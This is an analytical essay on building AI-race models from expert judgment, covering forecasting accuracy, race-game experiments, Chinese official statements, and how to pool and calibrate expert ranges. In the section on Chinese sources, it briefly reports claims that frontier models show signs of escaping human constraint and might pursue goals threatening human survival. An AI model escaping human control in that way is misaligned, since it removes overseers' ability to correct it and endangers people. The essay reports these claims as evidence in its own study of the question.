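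Supporters of these models often quote an accuracy of 90%. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported that figure in the agency's in-house journal after a testing programme that began in 1982, but he gave the same figure for analysts' traditional forecasts. He said the model's advantage was precision, because it predicted the exact outcome about twice as often. If both methods were right 90% of the time, most of the questions were probably not very hard. Bueno de Mesquita has also put some forecasts on record well in advance, including a 1984 prediction that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, as they did from 1989.

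Critics object that outsiders can't check the full list of Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts, many of which he made for paying clients, and that published accounts omit details of the calculation. Jason Scholz, Gregory Calbert and Glen Smith had to reconstruct parts of it for *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011). The most informative independent test is in *The European Union Decides* (2006), where a team of political scientists compared several models on 162 disputed issues in EU legislation. They gave each model positions and salience from the same kind of expert interviews. A plain weighted average did at least as well as the more elaborate bargaining models, including one that followed Bueno de Mesquita's approach. He later built a new model and reported in 2011 that it beat its competitors in most tests on the EU data.

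Much of the accuracy therefore probably comes from the experts' ratings, and a race modeller could probably collect the ratings and skip the proprietary bargaining model. But EU officials negotiate over hundreds of similar laws, and the experts who supplied the ratings could interview participants. Hardly anyone outside the Chinese leadership could rate the salience of AI disaster for each Politburo member, and no past decision is similar enough to test the ratings.

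### What people do in a race game

Experiments offer another kind of evidence because they show what people do during a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers, who each ran a competing company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were tied.

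The winner could also suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. Their choices among simple money gambles, a standard test of attitudes to risk, also did not predict how they would play. The researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing the earlier results. How often this group chose Unsafe differed from the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation. According to one caption in the paper, the 10% group chose Unsafe less often, but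 the regressions and the discussion indicate that it did so more often, as one would expect at a lower risk.

The rules themselves help to explain why attitudes to risk mattered so little. These are a player's expected points in a race of average length, nine rounds, if both sides stick to one choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
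|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 60% and 90%, a player does best to match the opponent's choice, so even someone who dislikes risk has a reason to play Unsafe if they expect the other side to. This fits the strongest pattern in the data. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Lasting differences between pairs may explain part of this. In the team's planned regression, which accounts for such differences, the corresponding estimate is weaker and just misses the usual standard of significance.

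The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, but this was significant at the 5% level in only one version of the regression. After both had chosen Unsafe, the same coefficients imply that being ahead raised the odds slightly. Choosing Unsafe also has little downside for a player who is behind in this game, because only winners can suffer a setback. In most race models, a disaster ruins everyone, including players who are behind.

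The volunteers played for small sums, and nearly half came from South Africa, so the experiment can't show how much risk a head of government would accept. It does suggest that asking experts for a single risk tolerance may be a mistake. They could instead estimate what a government would risk when it is ahead, level or behind, and again after it learns that its rival has cut corners. The idea that losing ground matters has some historical support. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

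### AI players and war games

Language models may be poor stand-ins when a modeller cannot recruit heads of government. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race game and versions with three to five companies. They found that the models tended towards extreme policies, while people's play was more varied. Even models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, to an opponent's last move or to being behind.

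Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing the codes for the two actions could alter its later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. A model's apparent tolerance for risk may therefore reflect an arithmetic error or the label on an option. Telling a model to play a cautious or hostile executive doesn't solve this, because the wording of that instruction also changes its play. The researchers say that the models' play is no replacement for human participants and that their findings apply only to the models and prompts they tested.

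War games with human specialists come closer to the real decision, but organisers can rarely run them often enough to measure anything. According to War on the Rocks, an American national security website, most war games that claim to be analytic have not adequately quantified statistical significance or run enough control games. The RAND exercises can show that beliefs about first-mover advantage change people's advice, but not how much they would change a particular president's tolerance for risk.

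### When a rival doesn't think as we do

War games are better at exposing mistakes about the other side. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a simulated crisis from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines. The Americans meant to reassure Beijing, but the Chinese participants were deeply alarmed because they thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit.

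Intelligence analysts call the Americans' error mirror-imaging, assuming that an opponent sees a situation as you do. A panel of only Americans would probably have agreed that the move was reassuring, and its range would have been narrow and wrong. The same could happen in an AI race. If an American lab stopped releasing models to work on safety, Chinese officials might suspect that it was hiding a breakthrough and tell their own labs to speed up.

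Experts on Chinese politics, and Chinese experts, can catch some of these errors. Publications by Chinese officials and state media are also evidence, though they have to be read with care. The strongest statement of 2026 was *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, published in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

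jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and that some may read it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Even the key phrase is open to interpretation, since some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. A panel working in two languages would need to settle what such terms mean before asking for probabilities.

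Other Chinese sources offer similar evidence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers warn about. In an interview with the party newspaper 人民日报 (People's Daily, 2026), the AI scientist Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush. China Daily published the interview in English in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and does not set policy, but the People's Daily chose to print his view.

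These statements are mainly about how large the risk is, and give little indication of what China's leaders would give up to avoid it. They also serve other purposes. Qing Yuan's essay criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and the experts in Chen's article urge Washington to stop treating AI as a contest with one winner. A government that wanted its rival to slow down would have good reason to publish warnings whether or not it believed them. Qing Yuan's essay also quotes a July speech in which Xi Jinping made four proposals, the first on openness and innovation and the second on awareness of risk.

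An expert can allow for mixed motives by asking how much more likely the essay would be if China's leaders were truly worried. Suppose the expert initially gives a 30% chance that the leaders put the risk of racing above 15%, and thinks they would be twice as likely to let the essay appear if they held that view. The expert should then raise the estimate to 46%. If the essay was almost as likely either way, the estimate should hardly change.

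The actions of governments and companies may be more informative. In early November, Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* reported that the two countries had recently held what was described as their first government-to-government dialogue on AI and made it a formal mechanism. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed to some "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Meanwhile, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Organisers should therefore ask about Chinese companies and the Chinese government separately.

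### Putting Chinese experts on the panel

Chinese experts may know which officials matter and how they talk about AI in private, but may not be free to share it. A scholar at a state university could get in trouble at home for telling a foreign panel that Beijing would accept a 20% risk of disaster, and one who said 2% might only be repeating the official line. Anonymous written answers reduce this problem, as do questions about observable behaviour, such as whether regulators would delay a leading model after a failed safety test. Retired officials and Chinese scholars working abroad can speak more freely, though their knowledge may be out of date.

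Averaging the Chinese and American answers straight away would be a mistake. Suppose American specialists think Beijing would accept a risk of up to 20% for the improvement in its odds, while Chinese experts say 8%. In the two-option example, these answers imply enmities of 0.64 and 0.15. Even if the Chinese experts are right about Beijing, the American figure may be the better guide to what Washington believes about Beijing, and so to what Washington will do. A developer that expects a reckless rival may cut corners even if its own enmity is low. Two governments that would both prefer to be careful could then race because one misjudged the other.

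The organisers should therefore ask both groups about both governments. Chinese experts can estimate how much risk Washington would accept, and how much they think Beijing's leaders believe it would accept. The organisers would also need to update these answers more often than most. Trump went from dismissing AI's critics to talking of joint guardrails in about two months, so a Chinese panel that met in September would have described a public position he had changed by the end of November.

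## Why do experts from industry, government and forecasting disagree, and should their answers be combined?

In the surveys so far, experts disagree a great deal, but their employers explain little of the disagreement, even though people in different jobs see different parts of an AI race. An engineer at an AI lab may have used models that nobody outside the lab has seen, and an official may have read intelligence reports on a rival's data centres. A professional forecaster has seen neither, but has a measured record of accuracy.

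### What each group knows and what may bias it

Lab staff know how much a new model speeds up their own research, which outsiders have to guess. But estimating a lead means comparing two developers, and an employee sees only one of them from the inside. Many staff also own shares whose value depends on AI being important, and some presumably took the job because they already thought it was. Staff may also be biased in opposite directions. A safety researcher who wants a bigger budget has a reason to call safety work productive, while a manager who wants to release a model has a reason to say that more safety work would achieve little.

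Officials may know from classified sources what a rival is building. They also know which offices must agree before a government acts, so they are good people to ask about risk tolerance. But an official whose government has promised to win the race may find it hard to say that winning is worth little.

Most superforecasters earned that name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others earned it by doing very well on Good Judgment Open. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the panel's first three surveys, about twice as long as the median expert.

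Superforecasters' record mostly covers political questions with short deadlines. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a forecasting workshop, cites only one study of their accuracy over longer periods, and that study covered quantities that change more slowly than AI capabilities. Forecasters who work from public information also cannot know about a lead that a lab is hiding.

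### How much employers explain

LEAP has the best design for comparing professions. Its first three surveys, in 2025, drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters answered the same questions. The organisers pay prizes for accuracy, which gives respondents some reason to answer honestly.

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on every forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The professions could still disagree, because with about 70 people in each group, the test would often miss a gap smaller than half the standard deviation among individuals. But even a gap that large between two professions would account for only about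 6% of the variation among their members.

The team also measured how much of the variation comes from individuals' own uncertainty. On many questions, each expert gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The team fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, then mixed the distributions. The variance of the mixture is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their mean estimates.

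In an invented example, one expert expects a lead of 5 months and another expects 11, each with a standard deviation of 3 months. The average of their variances is 9. Each estimate is 3 months from their average of 8, which adds another 9. The combined variance is 18, so the standard deviation is about 4.2 months. Half of the variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

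In LEAP's data, 49% of the variation comes from individuals' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between people. A modeller who relied on a single expert's range would typically miss about half of the variation, and one who collected only everyone's best guesses would miss the other half.

Superforecasters differed from experts somewhat more than the professions differed from one another. Their forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts' in 69% of cases, and where the two groups disagreed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%.

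By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer consistently more cautious than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did (2047 against 2050, if it arrives this century). They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' date. In the institute's next survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and experts gave 62%.

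Experts' employers also made less difference than expected to their estimates of the American lead over China. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic and the US government's testers all estimated the lead at about six to nine months.

The largest gap in LEAP is between the panel and the people who run AI companies. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The closest LEAP scenario was "rapid" progress by 2030. The experts' average answer for it was 23%, but the question's confusing wording makes that number hard to interpret. On a clearer question, the median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Anthropic's prediction that AI would match Nobel Prize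 winners in most fields by 2027 could imply that this would happen much earlier.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare the leaders' claims with LEAP's questions directly. Leaders choose what to predict in interviews, and they have an incentive to impress investors. But they have seen unreleased models, and few of LEAP's respondents had. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. Of the 76 industry respondents, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

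People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, were also overrepresented, making up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct both imbalances, and the main results barely changed. However, reweighting cannot show what the people who declined think, and they may include the staff who know most about unreleased models.

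### Disagreement about consequences

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to find out whether experts disagree about AI itself or about what it will do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast how the American economy would turn out, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The survey took eight hours on average, which may partly explain why the team contacted 4,866 experts and could use answers from only 121.

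Every group's median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%. The forecasts differed more when the groups assumed rapid progress and looked further ahead. For the late 2040s, economists then expected growth of 3.5%, superforecasters 4% and AI specialists 5.3%. These differences are small compared with individual economists' uncertainty. The economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1% and 7%, a range more than three times as wide as the gap between economists and AI specialists.

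The researchers then divided the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for only 0.3%. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that disagreements about AI's economic effects are mainly about how fast AI will improve.

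These numbers may overstate the contrast. Each scenario covered everything from research to housework, so two economists who both assumed "rapid" progress could have pictured quite different machines. Karger and colleagues read the economists' written explanations and concluded that such differences had a limited effect. They also had to leave out 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, because the answers those economists gave implied impossible distributions.

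If experts on AI races are like these economists, organisers should spend less of the panel's time on when AGI will arrive and more on what a developer could do with it. Two experts who agree on the date could still disagree widely about what a one-year lead is worth.

Foreign policy experts disagree about how widely the ability to build frontier AI models will spread. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked how far it will have spread by 2035. On a scale from two or three developers to dozens, 46% of respondents leaned towards the low end and 54% towards the high end. Only 10% placed themselves near the middle.

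In its July 2026 summary of the survey, CFR suggests that the two camps hold incompatible theories. One expects ever larger models to keep outperforming smaller ones, so that the frontier stays too expensive for most developers, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Views also differed by age, with 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The published results do not give a breakdown by employer.

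### The shortage of serving officials

These surveys provide little evidence of what government staff think. Most of LEAP's policy specialists work for research and advocacy organisations such as Brookings, RAND and the Future of Life Institute. Of the 362 respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 232 described themselves, including about 28 who worked in national government and about 23 who worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies. Only 3% were based in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides almost no evidence of official opinion in Beijing.

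The workshop on the US government's role brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. Former officials like these at least know how government agencies make decisions.

The organisers asked how likely it is that a government-led project will build and acquire the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States develops it by 2035. A race modeller needs this answer to know whether the president's or a chief executive's enmity and risk tolerance matter more.

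The average answer was 34%. Policy experts gave 40% and forecasters gave 28%. Policy experts also thought military or intelligence control of such a project was more likely than forecasters did (53% against 40%). With only 11 participants, one or two unusual answers could produce gaps this large.

Participants also gave 90% intervals, which averaged 11% to 61%, about four times as wide as the gap between policy experts and forecasters. The organisers asked where an ideal forecaster with all obtainable information would put the probability, so the interval describes how far better information might move the estimate.

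### What discussion changes

During the three-hour workshop, participants read one another's reasons and saw data on 35 earlier American technologies. The US government led 78% of the very large projects in the data but only 23% of past AI developments. Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates after seeing this, but most changes were small. Initial estimates predicted final ones with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

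A high R² between initial and final estimates shows mainly that participants kept their positions relative to one another, so it is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it sounds. If everyone had added ten percentage points, R² would have been 1 even though every participant had changed their mind. The two participants with the lowest final estimates came to recognise more uncertainty in their own judgments, widening their intervals from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%.

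The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants much more time for discussion. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for giving persuasive reasons, but the two groups' views did not converge much.

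In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 participants who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. After weeks of work, neither group had moved far towards the other.

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group gave it 40%, so part of their original dispute was about timing and what counts as a catastrophe.

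New evidence may do more than argument to bring groups together. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI's importance by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale up to 10. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them halved in nine months. The question was less divisive than extinction, but the result suggests that a race panel should meet again after major model releases instead of holding one very long meeting.

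### Three answers and four rules

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a rival would keep to an agreement to pause, and they answer 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The modeller could combine these in several ways:

| Rule | Result | Result if the lowest answer were 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Envelope | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.001 to 0.7 |

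To get the third result, the modeller converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1/9, 3/7 and 7/3. The product of the three is 1/9, and its cube root is 0.48. Converting back to a probability gives 0.48/1.48, or 0.32.

The mean suits a modeller who thinks one of the experts is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean of odds gives extreme answers more influence, which makes sense if an expert who says 0.001 has strong evidence. If the expert is merely overconfident, that influence badly distorts the combined probability, and a single answer of zero would make it zero whatever the others said.

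An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the modeller combines the answers before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose the rival allows inspectors in, and all three experts agree that this doubles the odds that it will keep the agreement. Their probabilities become 0.18, 0.46 and 0.82. The geometric mean gives 0.49 whether the modeller combines the old answers and then doubles the odds, or combines the new answers. With the arithmetic mean, combining the old answers first gives 0.54, while combining the new answers gives 0.49. To remove that inconsistency, the modeller would have to give more weight to the experts who had thought inspections more likely.

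The envelope includes every expert's answer, but it has no stated probability of containing the true value. Adding experts can only widen it, and a single extreme answer can set its upper or lower limit.

The right rule also depends on what the numbers represent. If 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 were estimates of a developer's enmity, converting them to odds would make no sense, because enmity is not a probability. Their mean of 0.37 is below the threshold of about 0.45 in the two-option example, so the model would predict careful work, even though the expert who answered 0.7 had described a developer that cuts corners.

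Combining experts' ranges is harder. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 2 to 6 months for a lead, and another gives 10 to 14. Averaging their lower limits and their upper limits gives a range of 6 to 10 months. If each expert leaves a 5% chance on either side of their range, both think there is at most a 5% chance that the lead is between 6 and 10 months. Mixing the two distributions instead gives a range of about 2 to 14 months, with very little probability between 6 and 10 months.

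The two methods also give different results with experts' actual answers. LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the mixture's were about 7% and 35%. Murphy and colleagues use the mixture because it shows the disagreement, but they note that mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a distribution that is not well calibrated and tends to be too wide. Karger and colleagues report the median of each percentile as their main result and use a mixture to study disagreement.

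### When to pool

The best argument for pooling is that independent errors partly cancel. Murphy and colleagues cite research from several fields in which a group's combined forecast was more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. A fixed rule for combining answers also prevents the modeller from choosing whichever expert gives the most convenient one. Because LEAP's professions gave such similar forecasts, pooling across employers on questions like these would hide little disagreement.

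But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Experts read the same papers and see the same benchmark results, and both groups in the 2022 tournament significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025. An average can also represent nobody's opinion. Averaging the Council on Foreign Relations respondents' scores would probably give a moderate number of frontier developers, an outcome that only about a tenth of the respondents expect.

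Pooling also requires deciding how much weight to give each group. In an unweighted LEAP average, the 119 policy specialists would have almost twice as much influence as the 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues weighted the four professions equally, which is reasonable, though other weights could be defended too. In a race panel with two officials and twenty academics, the pooled answer could depend on the weights chosen.

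Preferences should be treated differently from forecasts, because averaging them would not bring anyone closer to a true value. Karger and colleagues found only modest differences between economists' and the public's forecasts of growth and employment, but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Similarly, if a president and a lab's chief executive have different levels of enmity, a race model should include both numbers.

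Pooling experts' answers makes sense when the experts share a theory but disagree about an amount, such as how many months a lead will last. The modeller should keep the answers separate when the experts hold rival theories or when their answers describe what different players want.

### Running the model more than once

A modeller can avoid pooling by running the model separately with each group's inputs. In 2023 Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates when AI will transform the economy. They replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from the persuasion tournament and left the rest of the model unchanged. Epoch based its figures on historical trends and did not present them as its staff's overall view.

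| | Epoch's inputs | Experts' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
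| Group's own probability by 2070 | None given | 16% | 3.75% |

Growth in spending made the most difference. At Epoch's rates, the largest training run would cost between about $1.1 billion and $40 billion after ten years. At the superforecasters' rates, it would still cost less than $100 million. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's are 80% intervals and the others go from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. Still, the separate runs show, as a single pooled run would not, which input most deserves further research.

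The last row of the table, from a survey after the tournament, shows that both groups disagreed with the model more than with each other. Switching from the experts' inputs to the superforecasters' lowers the model's probability by 12 percentage points, but each group's own probability is about 49 points below the one the model calculated from that group's inputs. Some of this gap may come from the survey's definition of transformative AI as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The rest suggests that the forecasters did not believe the model, even though they had supplied some of its inputs.

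Organisers of a race panel should therefore ask experts to estimate the model's result as well as its inputs. After estimating enmity, the lead and the safety yield, each expert could say how likely the developers are to cut corners. If the model calculates 80% from an expert's inputs and the expert says 20%, the organisers can ask which part of the model the expert rejects.

LEAP's results are also a reason to run the model once for each expert, keeping that person's answers together, rather than once for each profession. Most of the disagreement is among people in the same profession, so one run per profession might give misleadingly similar results. The modeller can then look for patterns by sorting the experts' runs by employer, age, or whether the expert thinks frontier AI will stay expensive. If views on expense best separate the runs in which developers race from those in which they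 hold back, more research on the future cost of frontier models would be more useful than recruiting experts from a better balance of employers.

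## Are the elicited ranges too narrow?

Running a race model separately for each expert preserves their disagreements, but it doesn't help if most of their ranges miss the true value. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the ranges experts gave. If an expert's 90% ranges are honest and accurate, their coverage should be about 90%.

A single miss therefore doesn't show that an expert's ranges are too narrow, but several misses are hard to attribute to chance. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that an expert with well-calibrated 90% ranges who answers ten independent questions has a 7% chance of missing three or more, a 1% chance of missing four or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more.

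### How often the truth falls inside

Missing the true value with five ranges out of ten is roughly typical. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews earlier experiments and finds that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value 30 to 60% of the time. Advertising, petroleum and money managers did little better on questions about their own fields, where their 90% and 95% ranges usually contained the true value 40 to 60% of the time. Foreign exchange specialists did no better than novices when predicting rates a day and a week ahead.

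McKenzie and colleagues then compared experts and novices directly by asking 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% ranges on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. They warned the students to expect about four misses in the 40. Both groups were about as overconfident on their own subject as on the other.

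The experts did know more, and their ranges were centred closer to the truth, which raised coverage. But their ranges were also narrower, which lowered it. Suppose an expert's best guess for the length of a lead is typically wrong by 2 months and a novice's by 6. If the expert gives a range of 1.3 months either side and the novice gives 4, about half of each one's ranges will contain the true value. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected the experts to be much less overconfident than the novices. Readers of a race model may make the same mistake when they see that specialists supplied its inputs.

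Structured elicitation attracts more careful experts than a student experiment, but its record is not reassuring. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies that used Cooke's classical model, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions from the experts' own fields. About three quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy that a perfectly calibrated expert would fail only 5% of the time. The test also penalises medians that are consistently too high or too low, so the failure rate reflects more than how often the true values fell outside the experts' ranges.

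### Why people give narrow ranges

One explanation for ranges that are too narrow is anchoring, in which a person starts from a best guess, moves up and down from it to find the limits, and stops too soon. The evidence for this is mixed. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market* (2014) reports no anchoring bias when forecasters gave intervals.

People may also give narrow ranges because they want to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues imagine two estimates of a house's selling price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, but many people would still prefer the narrow one. Similarly, an expert who tells a government that a lead will last "between one month and six years" may expect not to be consulted again.

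The most important explanation for AI races is that experts tend to picture one version of the future and give a range for that version. For example, an expert might assume that American export controls will hold, and give a 90% range for the lead that is perfectly calibrated if they do. If the controls have only a 60% chance of holding, and the lead would be so much shorter without them that it would fall outside the range, the range has only a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) of containing the actual lead.

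Ranges that are too narrow cause practical problems. One American manufacturer asked its marketing staff for a range of future sales and used it to plan a factory's capacity. The range was too narrow, and the factory couldn't meet demand.

### The record on AI

The best test of forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. In September 2025 the institute that ran it reported on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that then occurred:

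| Result by 2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Individually, most of these results would fall inside a 90% range. Such a range leaves 5% on each side, and only one of the forecast probabilities, the superforecasters' 2.3%, is below 5%. But both groups gave each of the four results a probability below 50%. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four results would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

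The questions were not independent, since one wave of better models improved all four scores. At the other extreme, if the four results had to occur together or not at all, their joint chance could be as high as the smallest number in each column, 8.6% or 2.3%. Those chances would still count against the forecasts, but much less than if the questions were independent. In a race model, one surprise about the speed of AI progress could likewise put several inputs outside their ranges at the same time.

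In the same tournament, forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Wider ranges would therefore have helped with both sets of forecasts, whereas moving every forecast towards faster progress would have improved those about AI and made those about green technology worse.

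A more recent surprise concerns LEAP's median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and a quarter put it below 30%.

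It took 14 months. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. That September, OpenAI had released a solution to another of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

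This is consistent with the 60% forecast, because a forecaster who says 60% expects the event to happen more often than not. The timing fits less well, because the median expert also gave a 20% chance by 2030. If that means by the end of 2030, and the chance was the same every month, the probability of success within 14 months was about 5%. The proof came at about the early limit of the 90% range of dates that these answers imply.

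A well-calibrated panel should be surprised to this degree on one question in twenty, and LEAP has asked many questions. People also remember and write about spectacular results like the Riemann hypothesis more than benchmarks that improved as expected. The same advances in AI probably explain both the Riemann result and the Navier–Stokes solution, so they are not two independent surprises.

One early event can still change how much to trust one expert over another. If the monthly chance of success is constant until the end of 2040, an expert who gave 81% implied a 12% chance of success in the first 14 months, while one who gave 30% implied 2.7%. Now that the success has happened in that period, someone who had trusted them equally should think it about 82% likely that the first had the better picture of AI's progress in mathematics. This helps set the pace of AI research in a race model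 but has almost no bearing on how much risk a government would accept.

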